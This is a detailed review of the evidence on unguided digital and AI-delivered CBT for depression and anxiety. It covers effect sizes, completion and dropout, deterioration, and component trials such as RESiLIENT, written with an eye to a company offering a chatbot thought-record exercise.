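Harrer and colleagues' average of 0.72 for unguided treatment comes from trials of people whose diagnosis an interview had confirmed, so even these participants had some contact with a professional. About half of all their depression trials used a waiting list as the comparison. They rated the certainty of the evidence on depression as very low, mainly because the trials had weaknesses and their results were inconsistent. Their prediction interval for unguided treatment, the range in which the result of a new trial would probably fall, runs from −0.31 to 1.75, so the average is a poor guide to how well any particular new programme will work.

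Their results also show that comparisons between trials can easily mislead. Two trials tested guided and unguided versions of the same programme for depression, and the guided version did better in both (1.13 against 0.65 for Deprexis, and 1.52 against 1.25 for Selfapy). Yet when guided and unguided treatments for depression were pooled separately, the unguided ones did slightly better (0.72 against 0.62). Comparisons between trials with different control groups need the same caution. When the researchers adjusted for other differences between trials across all eight disorders, effects were only 0.13 higher with waiting lists than with usual care, a gap that chance could explain.

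*Effectiveness of unguided web-based interventions for the treatment of depressive symptoms* (Butt, Klein and colleagues, 2025) provides the evidence closest to the products at issue here, because it excluded every trial in which a professional guided people through the programme. It pooled 15 trials with 3,623 participants, but included only trials that had also measured quality of life, which leaves out much of the literature.

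In Germany, doctors can prescribe certain health apps that public insurers pay for. *Efficacy of prescription-eligible digital health applications for depression and generalized anxiety disorder* (Schmitz, Frey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the apps with permanent approval, which regulators had already selected for showing some benefit. Across 17 depression trials, the effect size was 0.49, or 0.42 without one Selfapy trial that had an exceptionally large result. Most of the evidence concerns one product, Deprexis. At the start of the trials, nearly a fifth of participants were in psychotherapy and about 30% took medication, so some of the improvement may reflect a combination of treatments.

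In *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps*, Linardon, Torous and colleagues (2024) pooled 176 trials of apps in general and found effect sizes of 0.28 for depression and 0.26 for generalised anxiety. Only 14% of the apps came with human guidance. A smaller review, *Efficacy of mobile applications in treating depression*, reports an effect size of 0.46 from 17 trials. Linardon and colleagues put the number needed to treat for depression at 11.5, whereas the 2017 analysis of web programmes gave 8, despite an almost identical effect size. The number needed to treat depends on how researchers define improvement and which calculation they use, so a company shouldn't use it to rank products.

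Unguided programmes for depression have an effect size of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 when compared with the usual mix of control groups. Compared with usual care alone, the estimates range from about 0.15 in the 2021 analysis to 0.38 in diagnosed patients.

The evidence for anxiety is harder to summarise. Harrer and colleagues found an effect of 0.79 for unguided treatment of generalised anxiety disorder, but this came from five comparisons and the interval ran from −0.63 to 2.22, which is compatible with harm as well as a very large benefit. The effect for social anxiety was 0.72, although no trial compared treatment with usual care. Schmitz and colleagues found only two trials of prescription apps for generalised anxiety, and their results differed too much to average sensibly. In *Transdiagnostic-focused apps for depression and anxiety*, Linardon, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found that apps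 aimed at both conditions had small effects in 19 trials with 5,165 people. The strongest results without a therapist are for insomnia. Harrer and colleagues found an effect of 0.90 even against usual care, but a company can't cite that figure as evidence for an exercise about sad thoughts.

### Missing trials and short follow-up

Small trials with disappointing results are especially likely to go unpublished. Reviewers check for this publication bias by looking at whether small published trials report suspiciously large effects. Shahtou and colleagues found this pattern in their mostly guided trials. *Modifiers of effectiveness and deterioration, and prognostic factors of adherence*, a review of internet treatments for depression around childbirth, reported an effect of 0.53 that was no longer statistically significant after correction for publication bias. The signs of bias are weaker for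 unguided depression programmes. Karyotaki and colleagues found weak evidence of it in 2021, and Schmitz and colleagues concluded that it was unlikely to threaten their depression result.

Other problems may inflate the estimates more. Participants know whether they got the programme, and they score their own symptoms. Many never return the final questionnaire. For these reasons, Schmitz and colleagues rated all 19 of their trials at high risk of bias. The manufacturer was also involved in every trial, if only by supplying the app. In *Identifying what works in mental health apps through meta-regression analyses*, by Kraiss, Fiß and colleagues (2026), only seven of 169 app trials had a low risk of bias on four or more of the criteria.

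Most app trials are also short. Kraiss and colleagues found that they measured outcomes after six weeks on average. Reviews of longer follow-up disagree. Butt and colleagues found no effect on depression at six months, while Schmitz and colleagues found an effect of 0.35 from four trials, all of Deprexis. The 2021 analysis also found an advantage at six months. The disagreement may come from the choice of programmes or from missing data. In the trials that Butt and colleagues reviewed, about 40% of programme users had stopped returning questionnaires by six months.

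### Whether people get worse

A person who works alone has nobody to notice if he gets worse. This was the concern behind the 2018 analysis, in which Karyotaki and colleagues counted how many people deteriorated by more than measurement error could explain. The threshold depends on the spread of scores and on how consistently the questionnaire measures the same person. For the PHQ-9, with a standard deviation of 5.4 and a reliability of 0.84, it comes to

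1.96 × 5.4 × √(2 × (1 − 0.84)) ≈ 6 points

By this standard, 5.8% of people in the unguided programmes deteriorated, compared with 9.1% in the control groups. For any worsening, even by one point, the figures were 26.2% and 35.3%. This comparison would have been hard to make from the original papers, because psychotherapy trials often don't report deterioration.

The result is reassuring, but 28% of the programme group and 22% of the control group didn't return the questionnaire after treatment. The researchers estimated the missing scores by assuming that these people fared like similar participants who did reply. If some left because they were getting worse, the true rate is higher. The trials also measured symptoms after 6 to 16 weeks, so they don't show what happens to someone who relies on a programme for a year before seeing a doctor. And the programmes had fixed content, so the trials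 didn't test the safety of a model that composes its own replies.

### Who the trials left out

Most of these trials required a minimum level of symptoms, and some also set a maximum. Of the 13 trials in the 2018 analysis, a Spanish one excluded people with high depression scores, and a Dutch one excluded anyone who met the diagnostic criteria for depression. Karyotaki and colleagues dropped 312 people from the 2021 analysis for scoring below 5 on the PHQ-9. The man who is upset about a silent friend might well score below 5. If so, the trials provide no estimate of the benefit for someone like him.

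The most important gap in the evidence concerns people at risk of suicide. Butt and colleagues excluded trials that included acutely suicidal people. One of the Deprexis trials admitted only people who scored below 2 on the suicide question of the Beck Depression Inventory (scored 0 to 3). Many of the other trials list entry criteria that don't mention suicide, so the pooled results can't show how people at risk fared. A chatbot open to the public has no entry check unless its developer builds one. If a user writes that he wants to die, neither the average benefit nor the low rate of deterioration is evidence that the exercise is suitable for him.

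The trials of web programmes also enrolled only adults, mostly in Western countries and often well educated. Schmitz and colleagues found no data on people over 70. Trials in adults can't show whether such programmes help the teenagers who now ask chatbots for advice, although *Efficacy of mobile applications in treating depression* found that depressive symptoms fell among adolescents who used apps.

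### Why guided figures don't fit an unguided product

A company looking for evidence on "digital CBT" will find larger effects than these. Shahtou and colleagues report an effect of 0.91 against waiting lists and attention controls, which they convert to 3.9 points on the PHQ-9, but a person supported the user in most of those trials. The unguided programmes in the 2021 analysis improved scores by about one point more than usual care. Using the 3.9-point figure for a product with no human support would attribute the effect of that support to the software. It would also rely on a comparison with controls that are easier to outperform than usual care.

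The evidence that digital CBT is as good as seeing a therapist is also weak. Shahtou and colleagues found no clear difference between digital CBT and face-to-face or book-based CBT, but they had only three comparisons, too few to rule out a large difference in either direction. In one of the trials behind such claims, conducted in Sweden, therapists guided people through the digital programme. Research comparing the formats in obsessive–compulsive disorder found that unguided self-help did worse than individual CBT, by 0.58.

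People also tend to complete less of a programme when nobody supports them, so removing the guide can mean they get less of the therapy as well as less help. Even 0.27 is probably too high an estimate for a ten-minute thought record, because it comes from courses of five to eleven modules.

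## How much of a programme people complete, and what that does to the effect

The effect of 0.27 for unguided digital CBT is an average over everyone assigned to a programme in the trials, including people who quit after one module or never logged in. Researchers keep these people in the analysis because leaving them out would undo the random assignment. The figure therefore already reflects the quitting in those trials, and a company whose users quit at the same rate doesn't need to discount it again. If its users complete much less of the programme than trial participants did, the company should expect a smaller average benefit.

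### Leaving the programme and leaving the study

Completion is how much of a programme a person does, usually measured as the share of its modules. Dropout means stopping early, so the dropout rate depends on what researchers count as early. Study attrition means not returning the outcome questionnaires. Someone can stop after the first module and still fill in every questionnaire, or finish the programme but not return the questionnaires sent afterwards.

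*Adherence to Internet-Based and Face-to-Face Cognitive Behavioural Therapy for Depression* (van Ballegooijen, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2014) lists two small trials of guided digital CBT in which the number of people who finished the programme differed from the number who returned the questionnaire afterwards. In one, 14 of 25 people finished every session but all 25 returned the questionnaire, so a paper could give the trial's dropout rate as 44% or as zero. In the other, 20 of 27 people finished but only 18 returned the questionnaire.

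Reviews often mix these figures. Van Ballegooijen and colleagues point out that an earlier review's average dropout figure for computerised CBT, about 32%, combined studies that counted people who stopped the treatment with studies that counted people who didn't answer follow-up questionnaires. They also cite a review in which 72% of people with a therapist's support completed computerised CBT, compared with 26% of those without support. Karyotaki, Kleiboer and colleagues (2015), in *Predictors of treatment dropout in self-guided web-based interventions for depression*, quote the same two figures as "average levels of adherence", which they define as the percentage of modules completed. The difference matters because if 26% of people finish a programme, the average user may still have done half of it.

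A recent meta-analysis of 79 app trials for depression and anxiety reports uptake and completion separately. In these trials, 92% of people opened the app at least once and 62% completed the required work, according to *Smartphone apps for anxiety depression show high initiation moderate engagement* in Psychiatric News. About 28% did not complete the final outcome assessments, according to *Only 2/3 of people actually use the apps they activate* on Scimex. The Scimex headline presents the completion figure as the share of people who used the app at all, although someone who did half the required work also used it. Lipschitz (2022) suggests a five-element minimum standard for how trials report people's use of digital treatments.

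### Completion in trials

Karyotaki and colleagues pooled individual records from 2,705 people in ten trials of programmes without personal guidance, most of them CBT. They counted anyone who completed less than 75% of the modules as a dropout, reasoning that most programmes deliver their core techniques by that point. By this standard, 70% dropped out.

| Point in the programme | Share of people who got that far |
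| --- | --- |
| A quarter of the modules | 60% |
| Half | 41% |
| Three quarters | 30% |
| All | 17% |

One Australian trial supplied 1,864 of the 2,705 people, so the pooled percentages mostly describe that trial. Its programmes had only four modules, and people assigned to CBT completed one on average. In the other trials, completion ranged from three of eight modules in a Dutch trial to seven of eight in Spanish and Swedish trials. The three trials with the highest completion each had 36 people or fewer in the programme, and two of them confirmed the diagnosis by interview. Karyotaki and colleagues suggest that human contact before treatment can make people feel accountable, which might explain part of the difference.

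People with only primary education were 26% more likely to drop out than people with higher education. Anxiety symptoms raised the risk by 18% and being male by 8%, while older people were slightly less likely to drop out. How depressed people were at the start made no clear difference.

People complete far more of a programme when they have a guide. Van Ballegooijen and colleagues found that participants in guided digital CBT completed 81% of their sessions on average, close to the 84% for face-to-face CBT. But the digital courses had only five to nine sessions, while the face-to-face ones had 12 to 28. Completing 81% of a seven-session course means having five or six sessions, compared with about 17 for someone who completes 84% of a twenty-session course.

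Fewer people finished the whole course in guided digital CBT than in face-to-face CBT (65% compared with 85%), but those who dropped out of digital CBT had done a larger share of the sessions (42% compared with 25%). No trial in the analysis compared the two formats directly. The face-to-face figures may also be too high. Some trial teams counted patients as having completed treatment after, for example, twelve of twenty sessions, and where the papers gave no further detail, van Ballegooijen and colleagues assumed that these patients had done the full course.

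The largest analysis so far is *An individual participant data meta-analysis of predictors of adherence to internet-based interventions*, by Tong, Panagiotopoulou and colleagues (2026). It covers 8,082 adults from 71 trials of guided and self-guided programmes for depression. On average they completed 60.5% of the modules, and 37.3% finished all of them, according to VU Amsterdam, the lead author's university, in *Younger people, men and people in work less likely to complete online* (2026). Younger people, men, people with jobs and people with less education completed less. Tong and colleagues found no sign that these patterns differed between guided and self-guided programmes.

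The finding about age matters for AI products because young adults use chatbots for mental health advice more than older people do. The average participant in the trials behind the 0.27 was 42, so a company with mostly young users might see lower completion than those trials did, even with an identical programme.

### Completion outside trials

People who join a trial have usually answered screening questions and agreed to take part, and many receive reminders, whereas someone who simply downloads an app has made no such commitment. According to *How do users of a mental health app conceptualise digital therapeutic alliance?*, an often-quoted 2019 review of 93 public mental health apps found that only 3.3% of users were still opening the app after 30 days. The Mental Elf cites another 2019 article, which found that people were more than four times as likely to use a digital treatment in a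 study as in everyday life.

Both figures predate apps built on large language models, and neither measures completion. A user who finishes a two-week course and then deletes the app counts as lost after 30 days. Direct measures of completion are less extreme, at least among people who register. *Predictors of adherence to a publicly available self-guided digital mental health intervention* followed 984 registered users over the three years after a 12-module programme opened to the public. Of these, 14.8% finished, slightly less than the 17% in the 2015 analysis, and 68.6% completed less than half. Younger users completed more, the opposite of the pattern in trials, so a company shouldn't rely on trial data to predict which of its users will stay.

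The completion rate also depends heavily on whom researchers count as a user. *Effectiveness of Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depressive Symptoms During Pregnancy* studied a six-module CBT programme inside an existing app. Of the people who visited the programme's page, 2.6% completed the programme. Of those who also clicked "Read" at least once, 32.3% did. About 5.4% of the app's users opened its mental health page, and 26.5% of those went on to the programme's page, so roughly 37 of every 100,000 app users finished the programme (100,000 × 0.054 × 0.265 × 0.026).

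The most recent data on a generative AI product come from *Real-World Engagement With a Generative AI Conversational Agent for Mental Health Support* (McAlister, 2026). The study covers 5,082 paying American users of Mental, an app marketed mainly to men, between October 2024 and March 2026. They averaged 11.8 sessions each, and a session typically lasted about 15 minutes. But 31% had only one session and another 14% had two, so a minority of heavy users pulled the average up. The analysis left out more than 10,000 American users who had not paid, and they may well have used the app less.

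McAlister also reports a "session-to-session return rate" of 92.6%. This is the share of sessions that were followed by another one, so it gives heavy users more weight. If nine users have one session each and a tenth has 91, then 90 of the 100 sessions are followed by another, and the return rate is 90% even though nine of the ten users never returned. The more useful figure in the study is that 69% of users came back after their first session.

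Completion can be high in ordinary care when a person supports the patient. In a digital clinic with weekly coaching, 106 patients completed on average 83% of a six-module programme, according to *Program evaluation of internet-delivered cognitive behavioral treatments for anxiety and depression*. But these patients had entered a clinic, so they may have been more committed than people who find an app by themselves.

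### Why people who do more also feel better

People who complete more of a programme tend to have fewer symptoms at the end. Karyotaki, Riper and colleagues (2017), in *Efficacy of Self-guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, found an association of β = −0.19 for unguided CBT. If two people start out equally depressed and one completes a standard deviation more of the programme, that person's symptom score ends up 0.19 standard deviations lower on average, or about 1.1 points on the PHQ-9. Tong and colleagues found an association in the same direction in their larger dataset (β = −0.30).

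These figures compare people within the programme group, and nobody assigned those people at random to do more or less, so the figures can't establish that doing more of the programme causes more improvement. Suppose a programme has no effect at all. Half the participants are recovering anyway, and their PHQ-9 scores fall from 15 to 9, while the other half stay at 15. The people who are recovering have more energy for the exercises and complete 80% of the modules, while the rest complete 20%. Within the programme group, those who did more end up scoring six points lower than those who did less. But the control group contains the same mix of people, so both groups average 12 and the trial correctly finds no effect.

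Karyotaki and colleagues acknowledge that people may complete more of a programme because they are improving, as much as they improve because they complete more. Education, free time or motivation could also affect both. But if some people stop because they already feel well, the data will understate the benefit of continuing.

Product data may also lack any outcome for people who left. *Improving Mental Health and Well-Being Through the Paradym App* reports significant improvements in anxiety, depression and well-being. Of the app's 3,237 users, fewer than a quarter came back to complete the questionnaires, and the improvements apply only to people in that group. These people had also used the app much more than the rest.

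Researchers have fairer ways to test whether doing more helps. One is to use information from before the trial to predict how much each person would complete, then compare the randomised groups among people with similar predictions. *Predicted Compliance With a Web-Based Intervention* does this for web-based CBT for anxiety and depression. Another is to randomly assign some people to a version of the programme that encourages them to do more, then see whether their symptoms also improve more.

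### What low completion does to the average benefit

If completion does matter, an effect measured in trials will shrink when fewer people finish. The size of the drop depends on how much people gain before they leave. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the people in the trials finished the programme and that only they benefited. Their effect, averaged with zero for the other 60%, has to come to 0.27:

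0.40 × effect in finishers = 0.27

effect in finishers = 0.27 / 0.40 ≈ 0.68

If a company offers the same programme to the public and 5% of users finish, the average effect is 0.05 × 0.68, or about 0.03. On the PHQ-9, that is a benefit of about 0.2 points per user instead of 1.6.

The calculation assumes that people who leave early gain nothing and that finishers gain as much outside a trial as inside one. The first assumption is probably too pessimistic. In the 2015 analysis, only 17% finished every module. If they accounted for all of the average effect of 0.27, their own effect would have to be about 1.6, larger than that of even the most successful guided programmes for depression. This is a rough check, because the 2015 and 2017 analyses share only some of their trials, but it suggests that some people who left early also benefited.

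Research on single sessions suggests the same. *A randomized trial of online single-session interventions for adolescent depression during COVID-19* (Schleider, Mullarkey and colleagues, 2022) assigned 2,452 American adolescents with raised depressive symptoms to one of three short online programmes. One taught behavioural activation, another taught that people can change, and the third, the control, encouraged participants to share their feelings. Three months later, adolescents who had done either of the first two had fewer depressive symptoms than the control group (d = 0.18). The effect is small, but each programme took only one sitting, and the control group also did a programme rather than being put on a waiting list.

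That result doesn't mean that the first module of any course has an effect of 0.18, because Schleider and colleagues designed each session to be complete in itself. Someone who leaves Bexley's group course after the first session has not yet tried behavioural activation or thought challenging. Single sessions also tend to be longer than ten minutes. They averaged 30 to 40 minutes in three studies of college students, according to *The Reach, Effectiveness, Adoption, Implementation, and Maintenance of Digital Mental Health Interventions*.

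The table shows how much the estimated effect depends on what we assume about people who leave early. Every row gives the trials' average effect of 0.27 when 40% of people finish the programme.

| Assumption | Effect in finishers | Effect in people who leave early | Average if 5% finish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only finishers benefit | 0.68 | 0 | 0.03 |
| People who leave early benefit a little | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
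| Everyone benefits equally | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The middle row seems the most realistic, although its 0.10 is invented. Even in that row, the average effect falls by more than half. The second assumption, about finishers, could be wrong in either direction. The few people who finish without reminders may be unusually motivated and gain more than the typical trial participant, or they may be people who would have recovered anyway.

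For the ten-minute thought record, how many users finish the exercise matters more than how many return after a month. The company could count the users who accept the offer, then how many of them list evidence against the thought and how many rate the feeling a second time.

### Whether AI gets people to do more, and whether they benefit

A programme that responds to what people write might keep them going for longer than a fixed worksheet would. Sekizawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effect of AI-Based Natural Language Feedback on Engagement and Clinical Outcomes*. They randomly assigned 1,187 Japanese-speaking adults to self-guided CBT with AI feedback, the same programme without the feedback, or a waiting list. Both programmes had six weekly sessions, each with a 15-minute video and a seven-column thought record, and everyone received email reminders twice a week.

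The AI was an older kind of language software, not a generative model. An animated character gave sympathetic messages, and the software advised users how to improve their entries, for example when they had written a feeling in the column for thoughts. The version without AI responded with neutral phrases such as "Uh-huh". The researchers didn't tell participants which version they had, so different expectations are unlikely to explain the results.

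With the AI feedback, 47.5% of people did at least three of the six sessions, compared with 39.8% without it. About half of each group did the exercise in the first week, but by the sixth week this had fallen to about 30% without AI and just over 40% with it. People who received a sympathetic message in the first week were much more likely to continue, which So and colleagues think is likely due to empathy. But people only got such a message if they did the first exercise, so the link may partly reflect how keen they already were.

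Depression did not improve more with AI. After seven weeks the average PHQ-9 score was 7.9 with the feedback, 7.8 without it and 8.3 on the waiting list, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The lack of a clear benefit over the waiting list is surprising, because an earlier trial of the same programme, with 60 working adults per group, found an effect of 0.65. Low completion may be part of the reason, but So and colleagues also point out that most participants had mild symptoms. The average score at the start was 8.7, which left less room for improvement.

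The trial provides little evidence on whether extra sessions help, because the AI added so few. It got only another 7.7% of people to three or more sessions. Even if doing that many lowered a person's score by three points, the group's average would have fallen by about 0.2 points (0.077 × 3), far too little for this trial to detect.

So and colleagues also compared people who did at least three sessions with the waiting list. In this analysis, the version without AI did better after seven weeks, but three months later only the AI version had significantly fewer people scoring 10 or more. Neither result is reliable evidence about the AI, because the waiting list includes people who would have quit the programme and the researchers did not correct for testing many outcomes.

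The increase in use was much larger in a second trial. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) tested their company's app, Limbic Care, which uses language models to lead people through CBT exercises and also offers open-ended conversation. They recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression and assigned 322 to the app. The other 218 received a digital workbook with the same lessons and exercises as fixed text. Participants could choose a course on low mood, worry or sleep.

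| Over six weeks | Limbic Care | Digital workbook |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times opened, on average | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use, on average | 61 | 16 |
| Average fall in PHQ-9 score | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Average fall in GAD-7 anxiety score (0 to 21) | 2.5 | 3.1 |

People with the app opened it more than twice as often and spent almost four times as long on it, but their symptoms fell no faster. The confidence intervals for the rates of change make a difference of more than about one point over six weeks unlikely on either scale. The Japanese trial also gave evidence that more use doesn't automatically bring more benefit, but this evidence is much stronger because the gap in use was so large.

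More minutes also don't necessarily mean more CBT. McFadyen and colleagues planned to measure how much of the therapy people completed, but used time spent instead because they couldn't track individual pages of the workbook. A conversation takes longer than reading the same exercise on a page, and some of the time in the app went on open-ended chat. The workbook's figures are also slightly too low, since 10% of that group printed it out. Even app use fell from 21 minutes in the first week to five in the last.

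The trial also shows that the word "retention" can be misleading, because most participants stayed in the study after they had almost stopped using the app or workbook they were given. In the sixth week, 83% of each group returned the survey, for which the researchers paid them. That week, people opened the app once on average and the workbook 0.2 times.

The equal results have at least two explanations. Both versions may have helped, with most of the benefit coming from the first few minutes of CBT. Alternatively, neither may have helped much, and people joined when they felt bad and would have improved anyway. McFadyen and colleagues favour the first explanation, partly because people who used either version for longer improved faster. But this is an association, like the −0.19 in the 2017 analysis, and people who were getting better may have kept using the programme for that reason. The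 trial had no untreated group, so it can't settle the question.

Within the app group, people who did more "guided sessions", in which the AI explores a problem before choosing an exercise, had larger reductions in anxiety, though not in depression. They had chosen to do those sessions, so the researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis. Testing it would require randomly assigning people to have guided sessions or not, and checking what happens in the sessions, because a log of minutes doesn't show whether a user examined the evidence or chatted about the problem. Limbic has studied the content of the sessions separately.

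## Whether one technique works outside the full treatment

The programmes described so far taught several techniques, usually over some weeks. A company that offers only a thought record needs evidence that cognitive restructuring helps people who get none of the rest of the course. A trial of the whole course can't provide this, so researchers separate the effects of the techniques by removing one from a treatment, assigning techniques to people at random, or comparing many existing trials whose treatments contained different techniques.

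### Removing a technique

In a dismantling trial, researchers compare a full treatment with a version that lacks one technique. In an additive trial, they add a technique to an existing treatment. Suppose PHQ-9 scores fall by 3.5 points in people who get both behavioural activation and cognitive restructuring, and by 3 in people who get only behavioural activation. Cognitive restructuring has added half a point of improvement. The trial can't show what cognitive restructuring would do alone, because nobody received it alone.

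The best-known dismantling trial of CBT for depression, by Jacobson and colleagues in 1996, compared full CBT with behavioural activation plus work on automatic thoughts, and with behavioural activation alone. It found no difference between the three groups. According to *Are the Parts as Good as the Whole?* (Bell, Marcus and Goodlad, 2013), researchers took this to mean that behavioural activation was as effective as CBT, and interest in behavioural treatments revived.

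But small trials often miss real differences. Bell and colleagues collected 66 dismantling and additive studies, covering 3,244 people with problems ranging from tension headaches to post-traumatic stress. The average study had 23 people in each group. They assumed one technique might add an effect of d = 0.24, half the usual difference between an active treatment and a placebo. A trial would need more than 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that. With 23 per group, it would miss the effect about seven times in eight.

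Pooling the studies partly solves this. Adding a technique improved the problem it targeted by 0.14 at the end of treatment and by 0.28 at follow-up, while removing one made no significant difference. The researchers' expectations may explain some of the contrast. People who add a technique generally believe in it, whereas many of those who removed the sideways eye movements from EMDR, a trauma therapy, apparently wanted to show that the movements were useless. The order of techniques also matters, because patients tend to improve most in the early weeks. This makes the first techniques look effective and any that researchers leave out look unnecessary.

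*Dismantling, optimising, and personalising internet cognitive behavioural therapy for depression* (Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 2019 review of dismantling studies for depression. Behavioural activation added 0.46 (interval 0.01 to 0.91) to the treatments that included it. Cognitive restructuring added 0.06, but that figure comes from three studies and its interval runs from −0.55 to 0.68. Cognitive restructuring could therefore be harmful, useless or very helpful, so the review is not evidence against thought records.

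### Assigning techniques at random

A factorial trial adds the groups that a dismantling trial leaves out. In the simplest version, called 2×2, each person is randomly assigned to get behavioural activation or not, and separately to get cognitive restructuring or not, which produces four groups. Here are invented average falls in PHQ-9 score for each group.

| | No cognitive restructuring | Cognitive restructuring |
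| --- | --- | --- |
| No behavioural activation | 1 | 2 |
| Behavioural activation | 3 | 3.5 |

The main effect of a technique is the average result of everyone who got it minus the average result of everyone who didn't:

behavioural activation: (3 + 3.5) / 2 − (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.75

cognitive restructuring: (2 + 3.5) / 2 − (1 + 3) / 2 = 0.75

The interaction measures whether one technique changes what the other adds:

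(3.5 − 3) − (2 − 1) = −0.5

Cognitive restructuring improves outcomes by 1 point for people who get nothing else and by half a point for people who also get behavioural activation. Its main effect, 0.75 points, is the average of the two. The 1-point effect is the relevant figure for a company that offers only a thought record, but papers on factorial trials usually emphasize the main effect.

*Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* recommends this design partly because every participant counts towards the estimate for both techniques, so researchers don't have to recruit separately for each. But with equal groups, the estimate of the interaction above is twice as uncertain as that of a main effect. A trial can therefore be big enough to show that a technique helps but too small to show whether it helps less when combined with the other.

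### Comparing many trials by their ingredients

A component network meta-analysis uses existing trials. Researchers list the components of every treatment and control group, then estimate how much each component adds. For example, if a course with relaxation beats a waiting list by two points and a similar course without relaxation beats it by three, relaxation seems to reduce the benefit by one point. Pompoli, Furukawa and colleagues used this method in *Dismantling cognitive-behaviour therapy for panic disorder* (2018) to study panic treatments, which mix relaxation, breathing exercises, cognitive restructuring and exposure to feared situations or sensations.

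Furukawa and colleagues applied it to digital CBT for depression. They included 76 trials and had individual records for 11,704 people from 48 of them. The table shows how much the PHQ-9 score changes when a programme includes a given component. Negative numbers mean improvement.

| Component | Change in PHQ-9 points | 95% credible interval | Trial groups with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural activation | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.8 | 84 |
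| Behaviour therapy for insomnia | −1.8 | −3.9 to 0.3 | 4 |
| Problem solving | −0.6 | −1.4 to 0.1 | 55 |
| Interpersonal skills, such as assertiveness | −0.5 | −1.6 to 0.5 | 31 |
| Cognitive restructuring | 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.4 | 74 |
| Relaxation | 1.2 | 0.2 to 2.3 | 36 |
| Non-specific effects of getting any treatment | −1.4 | −2.5 to −0.3 | 142 |

Only behavioural activation and the non-specific effects were clearly helpful. Relaxation may do harm, and the panic analysis had also found muscle relaxation detrimental. The researchers wondered whether relaxation looked harmful only because it tended to appear in programmes that taught too many skills, but the result was similar when they looked only at treatments with four or fewer. They also suggest that relaxation may work against behavioural activation, and that people who already feel flat may not enjoy being even calmer. They advise leaving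 relaxation out of future programmes and think cognitive restructuring would probably be left out too.

These estimates describe what a technique adds to a programme, not what it does alone. They also assume that a technique adds the same amount whatever accompanies it, which would be false in the invented 2×2 trial. Furukawa and colleagues checked for interactions and got similar results, but they may have had too little data to detect any. They counted a technique as present if the publication mentioned it or the programme gave it a lesson, and they had no record of who completed which lesson. Cognitive restructuring may also be harder than behavioural activation to learn from a website, and the interval around its estimate includes a benefit of almost a point.

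### Five skills, one at a time

The largest test of single techniques is a Japanese trial called RESiLIENT, which Furukawa, Tajika and colleagues (2025) report in *Cognitive behavioral therapy skills via a smartphone app for subthreshold depression*. It included 3,936 adults with depression scores of 5 or more on the PHQ-9. Their average score was 8.1, their average age was 43, and about half were men. The researchers excluded people who were already seeing a mental health professional, who scored 15 or more, or who scored 10 to 14 and reported frequent thoughts of self-harm.

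An app assigned each person to one of 12 groups of about 328. Five groups learned a single skill: behavioural activation, cognitive restructuring, problem solving, assertion training or behaviour therapy for insomnia. Four learned behavioural activation plus one of the others. The other three were control groups. Together, the groups form four 2×2 trials, each comparing behavioural activation, a second skill, the two combined and a control. All four trials share the same behavioural activation and control groups.

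The control groups differed in how much they offered. The delayed treatment group waited six weeks. The health information group read about exercise, nutrition and dental care and answered quizzes. The self-check group had no lessons but, like all the treated groups, filled in the PHQ-9 and received encouraging emails every week. The table shows each single skill's advantage as an effect size.

| Skill | Over delayed treatment, week 6 | Over health information, week 6 | Over self-check, week 6 | Over self-check, week 26 |
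| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behavioural activation | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Insomnia therapy | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Assertion training | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Cognitive restructuring | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Problem solving | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Every skill beat every control, and none of the 95% confidence intervals included zero, so this is the best evidence that cognitive restructuring can help by itself. The result also fits the 2021 meta-analysis better than it seems, because the advantage over self-check was 0.6 PHQ-9 points, well within the range that the earlier analysis did not rule out.

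The estimated effect of cognitive restructuring varies almost threefold depending on the control group. Scores fell by 3.1 points in the group that learned it and by 2.5 points in the self-check group, which learned no skill. The RESiLIENT team consider self-check the right control for measuring the effect of a skill, and health information the right control for a whole programme with its reminders and questionnaires. They advise against waiting-list controls in confirmatory trials. For a company whose assistant offers a thought record but no weekly questionnaire or email, the comparison with self-check is the safest guide.

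Effect sizes also look bigger here than in trials of more depressed people because scores in this mild group varied less, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points rather than six. The effect of 0.52 over delayed treatment is therefore only 1.8 points. By comparison, whole unguided programmes beat waiting lists by 2.5 points in the 2021 analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues.

The trial's published main effects are smaller than the figures for single skills, for the same reason as in the invented example. In the first 2×2 trial, the advantage over delayed treatment was 0.65 for behavioural activation alone, 0.54 for cognitive restructuring alone and 0.64 for both. The effect of learning cognitive restructuring was therefore 0.54 for people who would otherwise have waited and −0.01 for people who were already learning behavioural activation. The paper's main effect for cognitive restructuring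 is the average of these two figures, about 0.27.

The team attribute the overlap to the emails, weekly questionnaires and expectation of improvement that all the treated groups shared. These help someone who learns one skill, but learning a second doesn't add the same benefit again. When the team used self-check as the baseline, which already includes the emails and questionnaires, the overlap between these two skills shrank to 0.18 and could have been due to chance.

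At week 26 all the skills still worked better than the two remaining controls, although by then people opened the app for only a few minutes a month. The researchers see this as a sign that people had learned the skills and no longer needed the lessons. By then, pairs of skills were slightly better than single ones (0.08, barely significant). The researchers had not planned these later analyses.

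Other outcomes were less uniform. Insomnia therapy improved sleep the most. Behavioural activation and insomnia therapy reduced anxiety even compared with health information. No skill improved well-being more than health information did, so the trial gives little support for calling an AI that teaches these skills a "well-being assistant".

### How much help people had in RESiLIENT

No therapist took part, but the study conditions differed somewhat from downloading an app and using it alone. Participants attended a consent session on Zoom. Coordinators sent weekly emails, adapting templates to each person's progress, but were not allowed to discuss the therapy. The researchers also paid participants for returning questionnaires, for instance 2,000 yen at week 6.

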